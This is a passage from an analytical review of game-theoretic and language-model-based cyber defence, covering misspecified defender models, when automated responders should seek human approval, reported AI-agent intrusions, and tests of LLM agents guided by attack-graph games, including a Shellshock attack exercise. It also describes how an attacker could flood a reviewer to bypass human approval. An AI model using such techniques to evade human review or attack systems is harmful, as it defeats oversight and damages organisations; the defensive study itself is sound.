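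If the defender began with no preference between the models, Bayes' rule now gives odds of about 20 to 1 for the silent model. After 1,000 steps with 300 high counts, the odds exceed ten trillion to one. The defender then gives high counts no weight as evidence, although with this intruder each one should triple the odds of an intrusion.

Hammar and colleagues prove that the probabilities concentrate on the candidates that best fit the observations, provided the true model stays fixed. "Best fit" has an exact meaning here. For each candidate, take the average of

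ln(probability of the observation under the true model / probability under the candidate).

The best-fitting candidate has the smallest average, which is zero if the candidate predicts the observations exactly as well as the truth does. In the example, the average is about 0.15 for the silent model and 0.18 for the noisy one.

If play settles down, it does so at a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The name, as Hammar explains, combines Nash's idea of a best response with a 1966 result by Berk about where beliefs end up when the model is wrong. Three conditions hold at such an equilibrium:

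- Each player's strategy is the best one given its own model and its limits on planning ahead.
- Each player's model is the best fit, among its candidates, to the observations that arise when both play this way.
- The overall pattern of the defender's beliefs no longer changes.

A Berk-Nash equilibrium becomes an ordinary equilibrium if the best-fitting models predict observations exactly as well as the true one and both players can plan without limit. Without those conditions, the defender's strategy is optimal only under the defender's own model of the game, and the guaranteed minimum from the zero-sum case no longer applies. Play may also never stabilise. *Conjectural Online Learning with First-order Beliefs in Asymmetric Information Stochastic Games* (2024), a companion paper, likewise guarantees convergence to a Berk-Nash equilibrium only if play stabilises.

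Under the second condition, a mistaken belief can persist because the defender's actions affect what it observes. A defender that believes nobody attacks the backup server has no reason to inspect it, so it may never see the evidence that it is wrong.

### Testing the method with wrong models

Hammar and colleagues estimated the alert distributions from about 100,000 measurements on a digital twin with 64 servers. They then ran four experiments in simulation and one on the twin.

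In the first simulation, the defender had to work out whether the attacker planned one or two steps ahead, and did so after 5 steps. In the second, it had to tell from the alerts whether the network had 9 or 12 clients, which took 18 steps, or nine minutes at 30 seconds a step. When the number of clients changed at every step, the defender's probabilities did not settle. In both simulations, the defender performed worse as its guess moved further from the truth.

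The other two simulations used models that were certain to be wrong. In one, attacks always succeeded, but the defender considered only success rates from 0 to 80%. Its probabilities concentrated on the best-fitting rates, as the theory predicts. This error is fairly mild, since only one number in the defender's model of the game was wrong. A model that omitted a type of attack, such as the theft from the backup server, would be a harder test.

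The experiment on the twin compared the method with two fixed settings of Snort, one that blocks traffic on high-priority alerts and one that blocks on medium-priority alerts. The attacker attacked at every step and faked his network address. Halfway through, at step 50, the alerts changed:

| Alert | Clients before | Attacker before | Clients after | Attacker after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
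| Medium priority | 10% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| High priority | 5% | 30% | 30% | 80% |

Before the change, a medium alert was three times as likely to come from the attacker's traffic as from a client's, and afterwards the ratio was reversed. A fixed rule can't take account of this reversal, but a defender that revises its model can. The new method was among the best at both sparing clients and blocking the attacker. Snort's high-priority setting was also among the best at sparing clients, and its medium-priority setting was among the best at blocking the attacker, but neither did well on both.

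However, the defender's list contained both of these alert distributions from the start. The defender had to notice a switch from one known model to another, so the experiment on the twin didn't test how well it copes when the correct model is missing from the list. The attacker also followed a fixed strategy and did not respond to the defence.

A longer list of candidates would leave fewer gaps but take more time. The method converged in about 7 minutes with two guesses about the attacker's planning and 137 minutes with eight. Adding network models took less time, about 30 minutes for 192 of them. Fictitious play took roughly 80 hours to come close to an equilibrium, although Hammar and colleagues caution that the times aren't directly comparable, because the methods seek different equilibria under different assumptions.

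### Real attackers are not equilibrium players

Game theory is often criticised for assuming that attackers calculate their best move. A real intruder might attack at weekends out of habit, reuse a favourite tool after it has stopped working, or get bored and give up. All the attackers in the experiments described here were programs, so the results don't show how people would behave against a game-theoretic defender.

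A defender who plays a zero-sum equilibrium strategy doesn't need the attacker to be rational. The strategy guarantees a minimum payoff against every attacker strategy in the model, including foolish ones, but the defender may gain little when the attacker makes mistakes. The table uses the original inspection game, without the backup server.

| Attacker's habit | Inspect on 60% of nights | Best reply to that habit |
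|---|---|---|
| Attacks on 2% of nights | Loses 0.6 | Never inspect: loses 0.12 |
| Attacks on 10% of nights | Loses 0.6 | Any rate: loses 0.6 |
| Attacks on 50% of nights | Loses 0.6 | Always inspect: gains 1 |

Against an attacker who strikes on only 2% of nights, the cautious defender loses five times as much as it needs to. Nearly all of that loss is downtime from inspections that find nothing. At a company that suffers few serious attacks, staff would see the software interrupting work night after night for no visible reason.

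But a defender that stops inspecting loses 6 a night if the attacker notices. Suppose the defender faces either the occasional attacker or one who will exploit whatever it does. Never inspecting beats the cautious strategy only if the defender is at least 92% sure that it faces the occasional attacker. A few quiet weeks would hardly justify that much confidence, since a capable intruder might stay inactive to get the defender to stop inspecting.

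Defenders trained against particular opponents rely on real attackers behaving like those opponents, but nobody calculates how likely that is. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) found that some CAGE-2 defenders learned different strategies for different scripted attackers. This helps against those scripts, but an intruder could begin like one of them and then change its behaviour.

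Conjectural online learning is a compromise in which the defender estimates how far ahead the attacker plans instead of assuming perfect planning. But the attacker in this model knows the defender's conjectures and, as in the stopping game, has other inside knowledge that few real intruders would have.

### Noticing that the model no longer fits

Software can detect some of its own modelling errors, but not with Bayes' rule alone, because the rule only compares the candidate models with one another. In the example with the quieter intruder, Bayes' rule favoured the silent model by 20 to 1, although both models were wrong. The silent model predicted about 10 high counts in 100 steps and the noisy model about 60, but there were 30. Both predictions were off by more than six standard deviations. Checking whether the best candidate fits the data well enough would have caught this within the first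 100 steps.

Such a check would add to people's workload. If the software tests the fit every 30 seconds and one test in 1,000 raises a false warning, people receive about three false warnings a day. Reducing the rate to one in 100,000 would cut that to about one every five weeks, but the stricter test would miss smaller errors or take longer to find them.

An observation is easier to detect when every candidate assigns it zero probability, because Bayes' rule then divides by zero. Hammar and colleagues' theory assumes this never happens. It could happen in practice, because a distribution estimated purely from measurements gives zero probability to any alert count that never occurred in them. Engineers can smooth the distributions so that the calculation always works, but the software then needs another way to flag that an observation is new.

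Other errors leave no trace in the data the software receives. If theft from the backup server sets off no alerts, the observations still fit the old model. The organisation might find out from a customer, the police or a ransom note, and someone then has to add the backup server to the model. The alerts from malware like NotPetya might match a ransomware model well enough, but the model's payoffs would be wrong. A plan that allows for buying the data back is useless against an attacker who only wants to destroy it. An analyst could discover the attacker's aim by examining the code, which an automated defender that only counts alerts cannot do.

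Even when the software correctly reports a poor fit, it may not be able to identify the cause. A software update that makes harmless traffic noisier could produce the same mismatch as an intruder with new tools, but the update calls for new measurements and the intruder for an immediate response. An engineer who remembers installing the update the night before has information missing from the alerts.

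## Deciding when a person should be asked

An engineer who remembers last night's update could prevent a needless shutdown, but only if the software asks her first. A real intruder would keep working while the software waited for her answer. Asking is therefore another move in the game, alongside responding and waiting, and the delay counts against it. The same trade-off applies when a planner built on a language model abstains, meaning that it declines to act on its own proposal and seeks more evidence or asks a person.

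### Weighing the answer against the delay

Suppose the software has a response ready and can either carry it out now or ask a reviewer first. The rule below is the author's own simplification rather than a published result, and the numbers in the example are invented. The software should ask when

(1 − b)qC > b(dL + mV).

The left side is the expected benefit of asking the reviewer. With probability 1 − b there is no intrusion, and the reviewer has a chance q of stopping a needless action that would do harm C. The right side is the expected loss from asking. With probability b there is an intrusion, which does damage L in each of the d minutes before the reviewer answers, and the reviewer has a chance m of refusing a needed action, which loses V.

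Let b be 0.8, q 0.9, C 100, L 1, m 0.05 and V 100. If the reviewer takes 30 minutes, the left side is 0.2 × 0.9 × 100 = 18 and the right side is 0.8 × (30 + 5) = 28, so the software should act. If she takes 5 minutes, the right side falls to 8 and the software should ask. The two sides are equal at a delay of 17.5 minutes.

Whether to ask a person also depends on the software's belief that a response is needed. Suppose a needed response is worth 100 and a needless one is worth −100. Without a reviewer, the software should respond whenever its belief is above 0.50. With a reviewer who takes five minutes, it should do nothing below 0.10, ask between 0.10 and 0.90, and act by itself above 0.90. If the reviewer takes 30 minutes, it should ask only between 0.13 and 0.72.

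These figures assume a very good reviewer. In the triage study by Moosmann and colleagues, employees of a security operations centre sorted 83% of alarms correctly. If a reviewer were right 83% of the time about both needless and needed actions, q would be 0.83 and m would be 0.17. Even with a delay of only five minutes, the two sides would be 16.6 and 17.6, so asking the reviewer would do slightly more harm than good.

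Software can also act first and ask afterwards. Suppose the loss of 100 from a needless action builds up evenly over 500 minutes, and the reviewer can undo the action at any point. The table assumes a belief of 0.8 and the original reviewer, and compares the average losses with those of a defender that always makes the right decision at once.

| Choice | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Act without review | 20 |
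| Ask first, with an answer after 30 minutes | 30 |
| Ask first, with an answer after 5 minutes | 10 |
| Act at once, with a review after 30 minutes | 7 |

Acting first works best here because half an hour of needless isolation causes a loss of only 6. Acting first would do much worse if the harm came immediately or the reviewer couldn't reverse it, as when restoring from backup destroys a morning's work.

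The choice of payoffs may also determine, without anyone noticing, whether a person should be asked. In Hammar and Stadler's stopping game, a needless revocation of certificates carries a penalty of 0.29, while each 30-second step of an intrusion carries a penalty of 1. A 30-minute review during an attack would add a penalty of about 14, allowing for the chance that the intrusion ends by itself. A reviewer who stopped 90% of needless revocations would justify that delay only when the estimated probability of an intrusion was below about 2%, and the defender would then have little reason to act anyway. Whoever chose those payoffs in effect decided that revocations should not wait for human approval, although a legal duty of oversight might still require that approval.

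### How fast attacks move

Most figures on attack speed come from security companies, which base them on incidents they have handled and also sell faster defences. A common measure is breakout time, the time between an attacker's first access and their move to another machine. CrowdStrike (2026) reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal attacks in 2025, with the fastest taking 27 seconds.

Several individual cases are also well below that average. In *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, Brucato and Clark (2026) describe an attack that their team at the security company Sysdig observed. CrowdStrike (2026) gives another example in a later report on threat hunting. Two news articles, Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* and the Russian-language *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026), relay cases from Microsoft, Amazon and CrowdStrike.

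| Attacker | What the attacker did | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted intruder in a cloud account, November 2025 | Went from first access to administrator rights | About 8 minutes | Brucato and Clark |
| Criminal group that tricks staff by phone | Went from taking over an account to stealing data | Under 5 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| AI agent in a case described by Microsoft | Went from searching for exposed credentials to extracting secrets | 5 minutes | Eurasia Review |
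| AI agent attacking an Amazon decoy | Completed the attack | 12 minutes 42 seconds | *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* |
| AI agent attacking medical organisations in Argentina | Changed tactics after a block | 29 seconds | *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* |

Companies are more likely to publicise fast attacks than slow ones, so these cases don't show what is typical. Eurasia Review makes the same point about the Microsoft case. After changing tactics, the Argentine agent took 17 minutes to obtain five password hashes from the server that controls the network's accounts. That would have been enough time for a reviewer who responds in five minutes to intervene, but not for one who takes 30.

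The much-quoted figure of 22 seconds is the median time one criminal group took to hand access to another in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. It comes from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's Mandiant consultants. The time fell largely because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the original break-in. The second group can therefore start sooner, but the figure doesn't measure how long it then takes to do serious damage.

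Kutscher also reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage and for North Koreans who obtain IT jobs under false identities, the median was 122 days. A spy who has been copying documents for four months may do little extra harm during an afternoon's review. If L were 0.01 instead of 1, asking would still be worthwhile even if the software in the example had to wait a full day for an answer.

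So there is no single value of L to put into the rule. A defender that doesn't know which kind of attack it faces has to use an average, which a few fast attacks can dominate. If one attack in ten does damage of 10 a minute and the others do almost none, the average is about 1 a minute.

Damage may also come in jumps. Suppose an intruder causes a loss of 100 on reaching a second machine, is equally likely to reach it in any minute, and takes 29 minutes on average. The chance that he reaches it is then 16% during a five-minute delay and 64% during a 30-minute delay. With the other numbers unchanged, the right side of the rule is about 17 for the five-minute reviewer, which makes asking barely worthwhile, and 56 for the 30-minute reviewer.

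AI has probably raised L for some attacks, but only fairly recently. Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November 2026, according to Eurasia Review. *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* reports CrowdStrike's estimate that an AI agent can run about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with a few dozen for a person.

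Speed also makes these attacks easier to notice. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* describes the bursts of activity they can leave, and Google's analysts say the tools "trade stealth for velocity", according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). If a burst raises the belief to 0.95, the reviewer has little left to correct at the point when delay does the most harm. She has more to correct, and more time to do it, when a slow intruder leaves ambiguous traces.

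This pattern may not last. Google's researchers expect attackers' tools to improve, and companies run their own AI agents, which can look suspicious too. CrowdStrike says activity by AI agents now produces 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as activity by people, which makes it harder to tell attacks from expected work.

### How long people take

There is much less data on the reviewer's side. The times in CrowdStrike's 1-10-60 rule (one minute to detect a threat, ten to investigate it and sixty to remove it) are targets rather than measurements. Eurasia Review points out that a team can meet a five-minute target for acknowledging an alert before anyone has begun to investigate. For the approval rule, d runs until the software has received the reviewer's decision.

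In September 2026, attackers used two previously unknown flaws to enter the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* reports that the institute's team detected the intrusion in 19 minutes, prepared a first response after 19 hours and contained the attack nine hours later. The team presumably spent most of that time finding out what had happened, so 19 hours is not an estimate of how long it takes to approve a specific, well-explained proposal. But it shows how slow a response can be even after quick detection.

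Outside help may not shorten the wait for approval. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) describes a weekend when Greg Davison took calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks and found that the incident response firms he contacted were at capacity. This is one person's experience, but an approval process that depends on a consultant cannot work when none is available.

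The reviewer's delay also varies with the hour, and an attacker can exploit that. If a reviewer answers within 5 minutes by day and 30 minutes at night, the software in the example should request approval by day and act without it at night. An intruder who wants more time would attack at night if the organisation always required approval, while one who wants to provoke an outage would attack at night if the software acted without it.

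### Sharing out scarce analysts

Analysts who review proposed responses can't investigate other alerts at the same time. Suppose a team can inspect ten alerts in a shift and receives ten from headquarters, where a missed attack would do 10 units of damage, and ten from a branch office, where it would do 5. If the team always inspects the headquarters alerts first, an attacker who knows this will target the branch and do 5 units of damage. If the team splits its time equally, the attacker will target headquarters and have a 50% chance of escaping inspection, so the average damage is again 5.

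The best division of inspections makes both targets equally attractive to the attacker. If the team inspects each headquarters alert with probability 2/3 and each branch alert with probability 1/3, the average loss is 3.33 whether he attacks headquarters (10 × 1/3) or the branch (5 × 2/3). To do this, the team can inspect seven headquarters alerts on two thirds of shifts and six on the rest, choosing the shifts and alerts at random.

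In *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings*, Schlenker, Xu and colleagues (2017) extend this idea to many systems, alert types and analysts. They developed their scenario with experts from the US Air Force, whose networks generate millions of alerts a day. Automatic screening removes most of them but leaves thousands for people to investigate. In the model, each type of attack sets off low, medium or high alerts with known probabilities, and analysts differ in how long they need and how likely they are to recognise each attack. The defender commits to a randomised allocation of alerts to analysts, and the attacker, who knows the allocation probabilities, picks the system and method that suit him best.

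Finding the best way to assign alerts to analysts is hard because analysts handle whole alerts. In an example from Schlenker and colleagues, an analyst needs 0.4 of a shift for each alert of a certain type. A simple optimisation would assign her an average of 2.5 alerts per shift, but she can finish only two in any shift, so her average can't exceed two. The researchers prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. Their faster, approximate method lost less than 1% of the defender's payoff in small games where they could compute the exact answer.

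In 30 randomly generated games with ten analysts, 20 systems and four types of alert, the shortcut gave the defender an average payoff of −7.52, against −9.09 for a team that always took the most important alerts first and −9.65 for random assignment. Losses were about 17% lower than under the importance rule, which is a worthwhile gain and needs no extra staff. However, no missed attack in these games caused a loss of more than 10, so an average loss of 7.52 means that the team still missed most of the serious ones. The attacker was also assumed to know how the team allocates its time, which is the worst case for a predictable rule.

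Uninspected alerts pile up from one shift to the next, and an attacker may wait for a busy day. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) models this as a repeated game. In each period the attacker sees the backlog and then chooses his attacks, whose alerts mix with the harmless ones. The defender sees only how many alerts of each type are waiting and picks some to inspect. Tong and colleagues computed the strategies with a double-oracle method and tested it on intrusion and fraud detection. They report that it beat simpler methods in nearly all cases, even when some of its assumptions were wrong.

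An allocation game can also measure how much loss a request for approval causes by taking up analysts' time. In the example with two offices, suppose a request takes as long as one inspection, leaving the team time for nine alerts. The best achievable loss then rises from 3.33 to 3.67, an increase of 0.33 regardless of the reviewer's answer. The approval rule should add this increase to its right side. The increase is zero if analysts are idle, and it can be large on a day when they are already leaving serious alerts unread.

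### Attackers who flood the analysts

An attacker can leave analysts with less attention to spare by setting off false alarms. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *RADAMS*, call this an informational denial-of-service attack. In their example, an intruder repeatedly tries wrong passwords on a database while gradually changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The failed logins produce so many alerts that the operators neglect the warnings from the temperature sensors.

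Analysts are short of time even without such attacks. Huang and Zhu cite a survey in which organisations spent nearly 21,000 hours a year on false alarms, about the number of hours ten people work in a year. CrowdStrike's threat hunting service identifies more than 14 million leads a day and sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year, according to ASIS International. That is roughly one notification for every 140,000 leads.

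Huang and Zhu propose software that makes some alerts less noticeable, so that the operator can finish inspecting the others. It uses the results of earlier inspections to learn which categories to play down. A simplified calculation shows why this can help. Suppose an inspection takes five minutes, alerts arrive at random, and each new one makes the operator abandon the inspection in progress. If alerts average one every ten minutes, she finishes 61% of her inspections. If an attacker raises the rate to one a minute, she finishes fewer than 1%.

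If the software now shows the analyst one alert in five, chosen at random, she finishes 37% of those she sees. The chance that a real attack gets a full inspection rises from 0.7% to 7.4%, and no other proportion does better. The attacker still has a 92.6% chance of avoiding full inspection. To improve on this, the software has to use the alerts' categories to guess which alerts matter, but the attacker can then try to put the real attack in a category the software hides.

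In simulations by Huang and Zhu, the method reduced the risk from flooding by up to 20% compared with showing every alert. The simulated operators follow psychological findings about stress and attention, including a rule that performance is best under moderate stress. Real analysts might react differently to a screen that hides some of their alerts. They may look through the hidden ones anyway because they know they are responsible for any attack they miss.

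An attacker can also flood a reviewer with approval requests. Suppose forged evidence produces ten requests at once, each with a belief of 0.8, and a single reviewer needs five minutes for each. The original rule makes waiting worthwhile for up to 17.5 minutes, so the software sends her the first three and carries out the other seven by itself. An attacker who wants to take machines offline could therefore bypass the reviewer by filling her queue. If the organisation insists on approval for all ten, the last request waits 50 minutes, and the attacker can delay the response to a real intrusion by placing nine false ones ahead of it.

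### People and software against the same attacker

A reviewer is useful only if she makes good decisions. In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) let people and automated defenders play the same game against an attacker that used reinforcement learning. The network had six nodes, each holding data. In each of 40 rounds, the defender chose one node to protect while the attacker chose one to attack, and the attack succeeded if they chose different nodes. The score was the share of the data, by value, that remained safe.

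The 80 participants worked in software or IT and joined through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. All saw the payoffs and the attacker's choice after each round. Half also saw forecasts on the network diagram. The forecasts combined the attacker's learned behaviour with the likelihood that each attack would succeed, but didn't recommend a node.

| Result | Payoffs only | With forecasts |
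|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.853 | 0.859 |
| Chose the same node again after a success | 27% | 36% |
| Chose the same node again after a failure | 8% | 13% |
| Average length of the session | 460 seconds | 378 seconds |

The forecasts did not reliably change the score, although a study of this size could easily have missed a small benefit. Participants also chose their own task listing instead of being randomly assigned to one.

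The people were ahead of both automated defenders in the first ten rounds, behind in the next ten, and ahead again in the last twenty. The last ten rounds are the most informative, because by then the attacker made only about 8% of its moves at random, compared with about two thirds at the start. But the differences were small, and the results overlapped in every stage. Aref and colleagues do not treat the differences as evidence that people are better.

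The score barely separates good defenders from bad ones, because at most one of the six nodes can fall in a round and most of the data is always safe. If both sides picked nodes at random, the average score would be 31/36, or about 0.861, slightly above what either group of participants achieved. The participants' attacker was harder to beat than a random one, but an average score near 0.86 does not prove skill.

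If people had picked at random, they would have repeated their last choice 17% of the time. They repeated it much more often after a success and less often after a failure, while the automated defenders showed no comparable pattern. An attacker who noticed this could break into one node and then attack the one the person had just been guarding. This is a good reason to let software do the randomising when a strategy calls for it. In the inspection game, for instance, a manager could approve the 60% rate and let the computer make each night's draw.

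The experiment provides little evidence about q and m, however, because participants knew an attack was coming in every round and neither judged alerts nor reviewed a proposal. In the Swedish test on a cyber range, where false alarms were the main difficulty, the few human operators did far better than the software against the exploring attacker. People may therefore be more useful for recognising ordinary work than for outguessing an opponent.

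### Reviewers who stop checking

The participants who saw forecasts finished about 80 seconds sooner on average. Aref and colleagues suggest that the forecasts may have helped participants focus, or that participants may have followed the numbers without thinking much about them. The second explanation would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly. The experiment can't distinguish the two. Aref and colleagues propose showing people some inaccurate forecasts, which should lower the scores of those who follow them blindly.

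Related experiments give some reason for concern. In one, explanations made people more likely to accept a computer's advice without making the joint decisions more accurate. In another, displaying the computer's confidence helped when that confidence was accurate and did harm when it wasn't. A review of many studies found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, mainly on decision-making tasks. Few of these results come from security work, so they are only a rough guide to how an analyst would respond to a proposal to isolate a server.

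A reviewer who approves everything never stops a needless action, so her q is zero. The left side of the approval rule is then also zero, and consulting her adds delay with no benefit. Her record may still look good, because if she is consulted when the software's belief is 0.85 and its beliefs are accurate, she will be right 85% of the time.

Alert fatigue can cause the opposite mistake. If the software asks at a belief of 0.20, four requests in five are needless. A tired reviewer may start refusing them out of habit, much as Axelsson expected operators to stop trusting a device with too many false alarms. In the example, the ideal range of 0.10 to 0.90 for asking therefore includes requests that could lead a reviewer into either habit.

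An organisation can measure q by mixing in requests it knows are needless and counting how many the reviewer stops. If q is around 0.9, about 35 of these requests would be enough to estimate it to within ten percentage points. The organisation would need to test m separately with staged attacks. The tests take some of the reviewer's time, and the software has to be able to cancel a planted action if she approves it.

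Loss of skill is harder to measure because it takes longer to appear. Aref and colleagues watched each participant for only minutes, and they recommend longer studies with professional defenders. But it is easy to see how analysts could lose skill through lack of practice. If software handles 19 of the 20 cases an analyst used to decide each week, she gets a twentieth of the practice, and the case that still reaches her is probably the most difficult one.

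The approval rule could make this worse, because it treats the reviewer's ability as fixed. Suppose a lack of practice lowers her q from 0.9 to 0.5, raises m from 0.05 to 0.10 and doubles her five-minute response time. At a belief of 0.8, the left side of the rule falls from 18 to 10 and the right side rises from 8 to 16. Under the rule, the software should now stop asking her, so she gets even less practice. To keep a reviewer able to catch the software's mistakes, an organisation may have to send her some cases that the rule would let the software handle alone, preferably ones where a delay does little harm.

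## Language-model defenders and game-theoretic guidance

A reviewer can approve or refuse only the actions the software proposes, and the defenders described so far choose those actions from a list that people wrote in advance. A large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, doesn't need such a list. Given the login records from the accounts clerk's case and a description of the network, it could suggest revoking the account, searching for other places where the password works and phoning the clerk, even if no engineer had thought to list them.

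Language models also work directly on logs, which contain details that the stopping game's weighted alert count leaves out, such as the name of the malware and the address it contacts. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) argues that methods based on games or reinforcement learning need a simulator, and that accurate simulators are rarely available.

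A defender that relies on a language model's proposals gives up the guaranteed limit on average loss that a zero-sum equilibrium provides, because nobody has specified what the attacker can do or computed a response to it. The model can also hallucinate, producing something plausible but wrong. Some researchers have tried to recover some assurance by solving a game and giving the model the solution as advice. Others make the software abstain when the model's predictions conflict.

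### Drawing the attack graph from logs

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) take the advice approach with a method called Generative Cut-the-Rope. It extends Cut-the-Rope, an older game played on an attack graph that experts had to draw by hand. The graph's nodes represent elements such as machines, services and weaknesses, and its links show what an attacker can reach from each one. Most of the team works at Alias Robotics, which develops the agent framework and the language model used in the main tests.

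The method runs in a loop alongside an AI agent that is attacking or defending a system:

1. A language model turns the agent's log into a graph of 4 to 25 nodes and marks the vulnerable ones.
2. Ordinary software removes loops and dead ends, and connects everything to a single starting point.
3. It scores each link by how much effort the next vulnerability took to reach.
4. It solves a game on the graph for both sides.
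5. It turns the solution into a short digest and inserts this into the agent's standing instructions. The cycle repeats after every five interactions, or about 80 uses of a tool.

The effort score combines the number of messages, the amount of text and the cost of computation. For messages it is

1 − (messages to the next vulnerable node − 1) / (messages in the whole log − 1).

In a log of 101 messages, a vulnerability 11 messages away scores 0.90 and one 51 messages away scores 0.50. A high score therefore means an easy step, which contradicts the text beside the formula. The score also depends on how one agent happened to work, so an easy vulnerability will look hard to reach if the agent wasted 40 messages on a dead end before finding it.

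To check the graphs, two outside professionals drew their own from the logs of five real security tests. They needed 30 to 90 minutes for each graph, while the language models took less than a minute. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the models found 70–90% of the experts' key nodes but often missed details such as early reconnaissance. That range can't be right for every model on every log unless some expert nodes didn't count as key, because for one website the experts drew nine nodes and three of the five models drew only four, five and six.

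Agreement on nodes is also weak evidence of agreement on the routes between them, which determine the solution of the game. On another website's log, the experts' graph led to a strategy of inspecting the same node every time, while the graph from OpenAI's o3 model led to splitting inspections equally between two nodes.

### An inspection game on the graph

In each round, the defender inspects one node while the attacker advances a random number of steps along his chosen route. In the experiments, he averages two steps per round and makes no progress in about 14% of rounds. Inspecting any node ahead of him on that route cuts it and forces him to start again.

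One published example has two routes that matter, one through a database and one through a file upload. The published solution implies that, if the defender is inspecting the other route, the attacker gets through with a probability of about 5.2% by the database and 10.8% by the file upload. Let q be the share of inspections on the file-upload route. The defender does best when both routes are equally attractive:

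q × 5.2% = (1 − q) × 10.8%, which gives q ≈ 0.67.

The attacker then succeeds about 3.5% of the time by either route. As in the earlier inspection game, this result depends on the numbers assumed. It also covers only one round, and an attacker who could try in 20 independent rounds would succeed at least once with a probability of about 51%.

In the game's solution for each of the five expert-drawn graphs, the attacker has zero chance of success and the defender always inspects the same node. An expert could probably have picked out that bottleneck without solving a game. Someone who saw only the zero could mistake a hopeless position for a safe one, because the software returns zero both when an inspection always stops the attacker and when the starting point leads straight to a vulnerability, leaving the defender nowhere to inspect.

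The equilibrium guarantee doesn't apply to the agent either. It covers only the routes in the graph, and the agent receives the strategy as written advice that it may ignore. The method has no step that picks a route at random so that the file-upload route is inspected 67% of the time. If the agent always inspects the node with the highest probability, an attacker who notices can use the database route.

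### What 44 attack runs measured

The main test of the digest was an attack. An agent had 40 minutes to break into a practice system through Shellshock, a software flaw made public in 2014, and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared three conditions:

| Guidance | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |
| Game solution, put into words by a fixed template | 15 | 3 | 20.0% |
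| Game solution, put into words by a language model | 14 | 6 | 42.9% |

The paper's summary attributes a rise from 20.0% to 42.9% to adding the digest. But the agents had a digest based on the game in both cases, so the rise measures the benefit of having a language model write it. Elsewhere the paper claims a 3.21-fold gain, from 13.3% without guidance to 42.9%, which is the right comparison for the whole method.

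Both claims rest on small samples. If guidance had no effect, there would be about an 11% chance, by Fisher's exact test, of a gap at least as large as the one between two successes in 15 and six in 14. For the two kinds of digest, the chance is about 25%.

The study also lacks a condition in which a language model summarises the agent's progress without solving a game. Such a summary might help just as much, since it would remind the agent what it had already tried. The template digest also contained the game's results, but it produced only one more success than no guidance. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say the digest suppresses hallucinations, but they infer this from higher success and steadier tool use, not from a count of hallucinations.

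Better performance in attack is weak evidence of better performance in defence. An attacker needs only one route to succeed and loses little by trying the wrong one, but a defender who shuts down the wrong server interrupts people's work.

### Contests between guided teams

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested defence in two contests rated "very easy", Cowsay and Pingpong, where each team had one agent attacking and another defending. The table shows the share of matches the first team won and lost. The rest were draws.

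| First team | Opponent | Cowsay: won, lost | Pingpong: won, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the attacker guided | No guidance | 33.3%, 42.9% | 19.0%, 23.8% |
| Only the defender guided | No guidance | 57.1%, 28.6% | 25.0%, 15.0% |
| Both guided, separate graphs | No guidance | 52.9%, 23.5% | 13.6%, 31.8% |
| Both guided, shared graph | No guidance | 38.1%, 33.3% | 52.4%, 28.6% |
| Both guided, shared graph | Both guided, separate graphs | 55.0%, 15.0% | 42.9%, 14.3% |

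The paper reports 25 matches for each pairing, but its percentages are not all multiples of 4%, as 25 matches would require. They are consistent with totals of 17 to 22 matches per pairing. If those totals are right, the team with a guided defender won 12 and lost 6 in Cowsay, and won 5 and lost 3 in Pingpong, for a combined 17 wins and 9 losses. This is the most relevant result for automated defence, and it is encouraging, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in six.

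In the paper's headline results, the team with a shared graph beat the unguided team by about 1.8 to 1 in Pingpong and the separately guided team by 3.7 to 1 in Cowsay. It apparently beat the unguided team in eight Cowsay matches and lost to it in seven.

Guiding only the attacker did slightly worse than no guidance, which fits poorly with the results of the 44 runs. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest that the guided attacker kept pursuing a route that no longer worked because the digest is part of its standing instructions and outweighs newer information. A guided defender could make the same mistake by continuing to watch the database after the attacker has moved on.

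### A planner that can decline to act

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, don't solve a game. Their planner tries to detect when the language model is unreliable and abstains when it is. At each stage of an incident it does the following:

1. The language model proposes three candidate actions.
2. For each one, the same model predicts how long recovery would still take afterwards.
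3. The software calculates how closely the three predictions agree.
4. If they agree closely enough, the software picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery. Otherwise it abstains and gets feedback on that action from a digital twin or a security expert. It adds the feedback to the prompt, and the model proposes three new actions.

The consistency score in step 3 is

exp(−0.9 × average squared distance of the predictions from their mean).

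The score equals 1 when the predictions are identical and falls towards 0 as they spread out. In the experiments, the planner acted only when the score was above 0.9. Hammar and colleagues give 10, 12 and 11 remaining actions as an example of similar estimates, but these score only 0.55, so the planner would abstain. Even 10, 10 and 11 would score only 0.82. If the predictions are whole numbers, the planner acts only when all three are the same.

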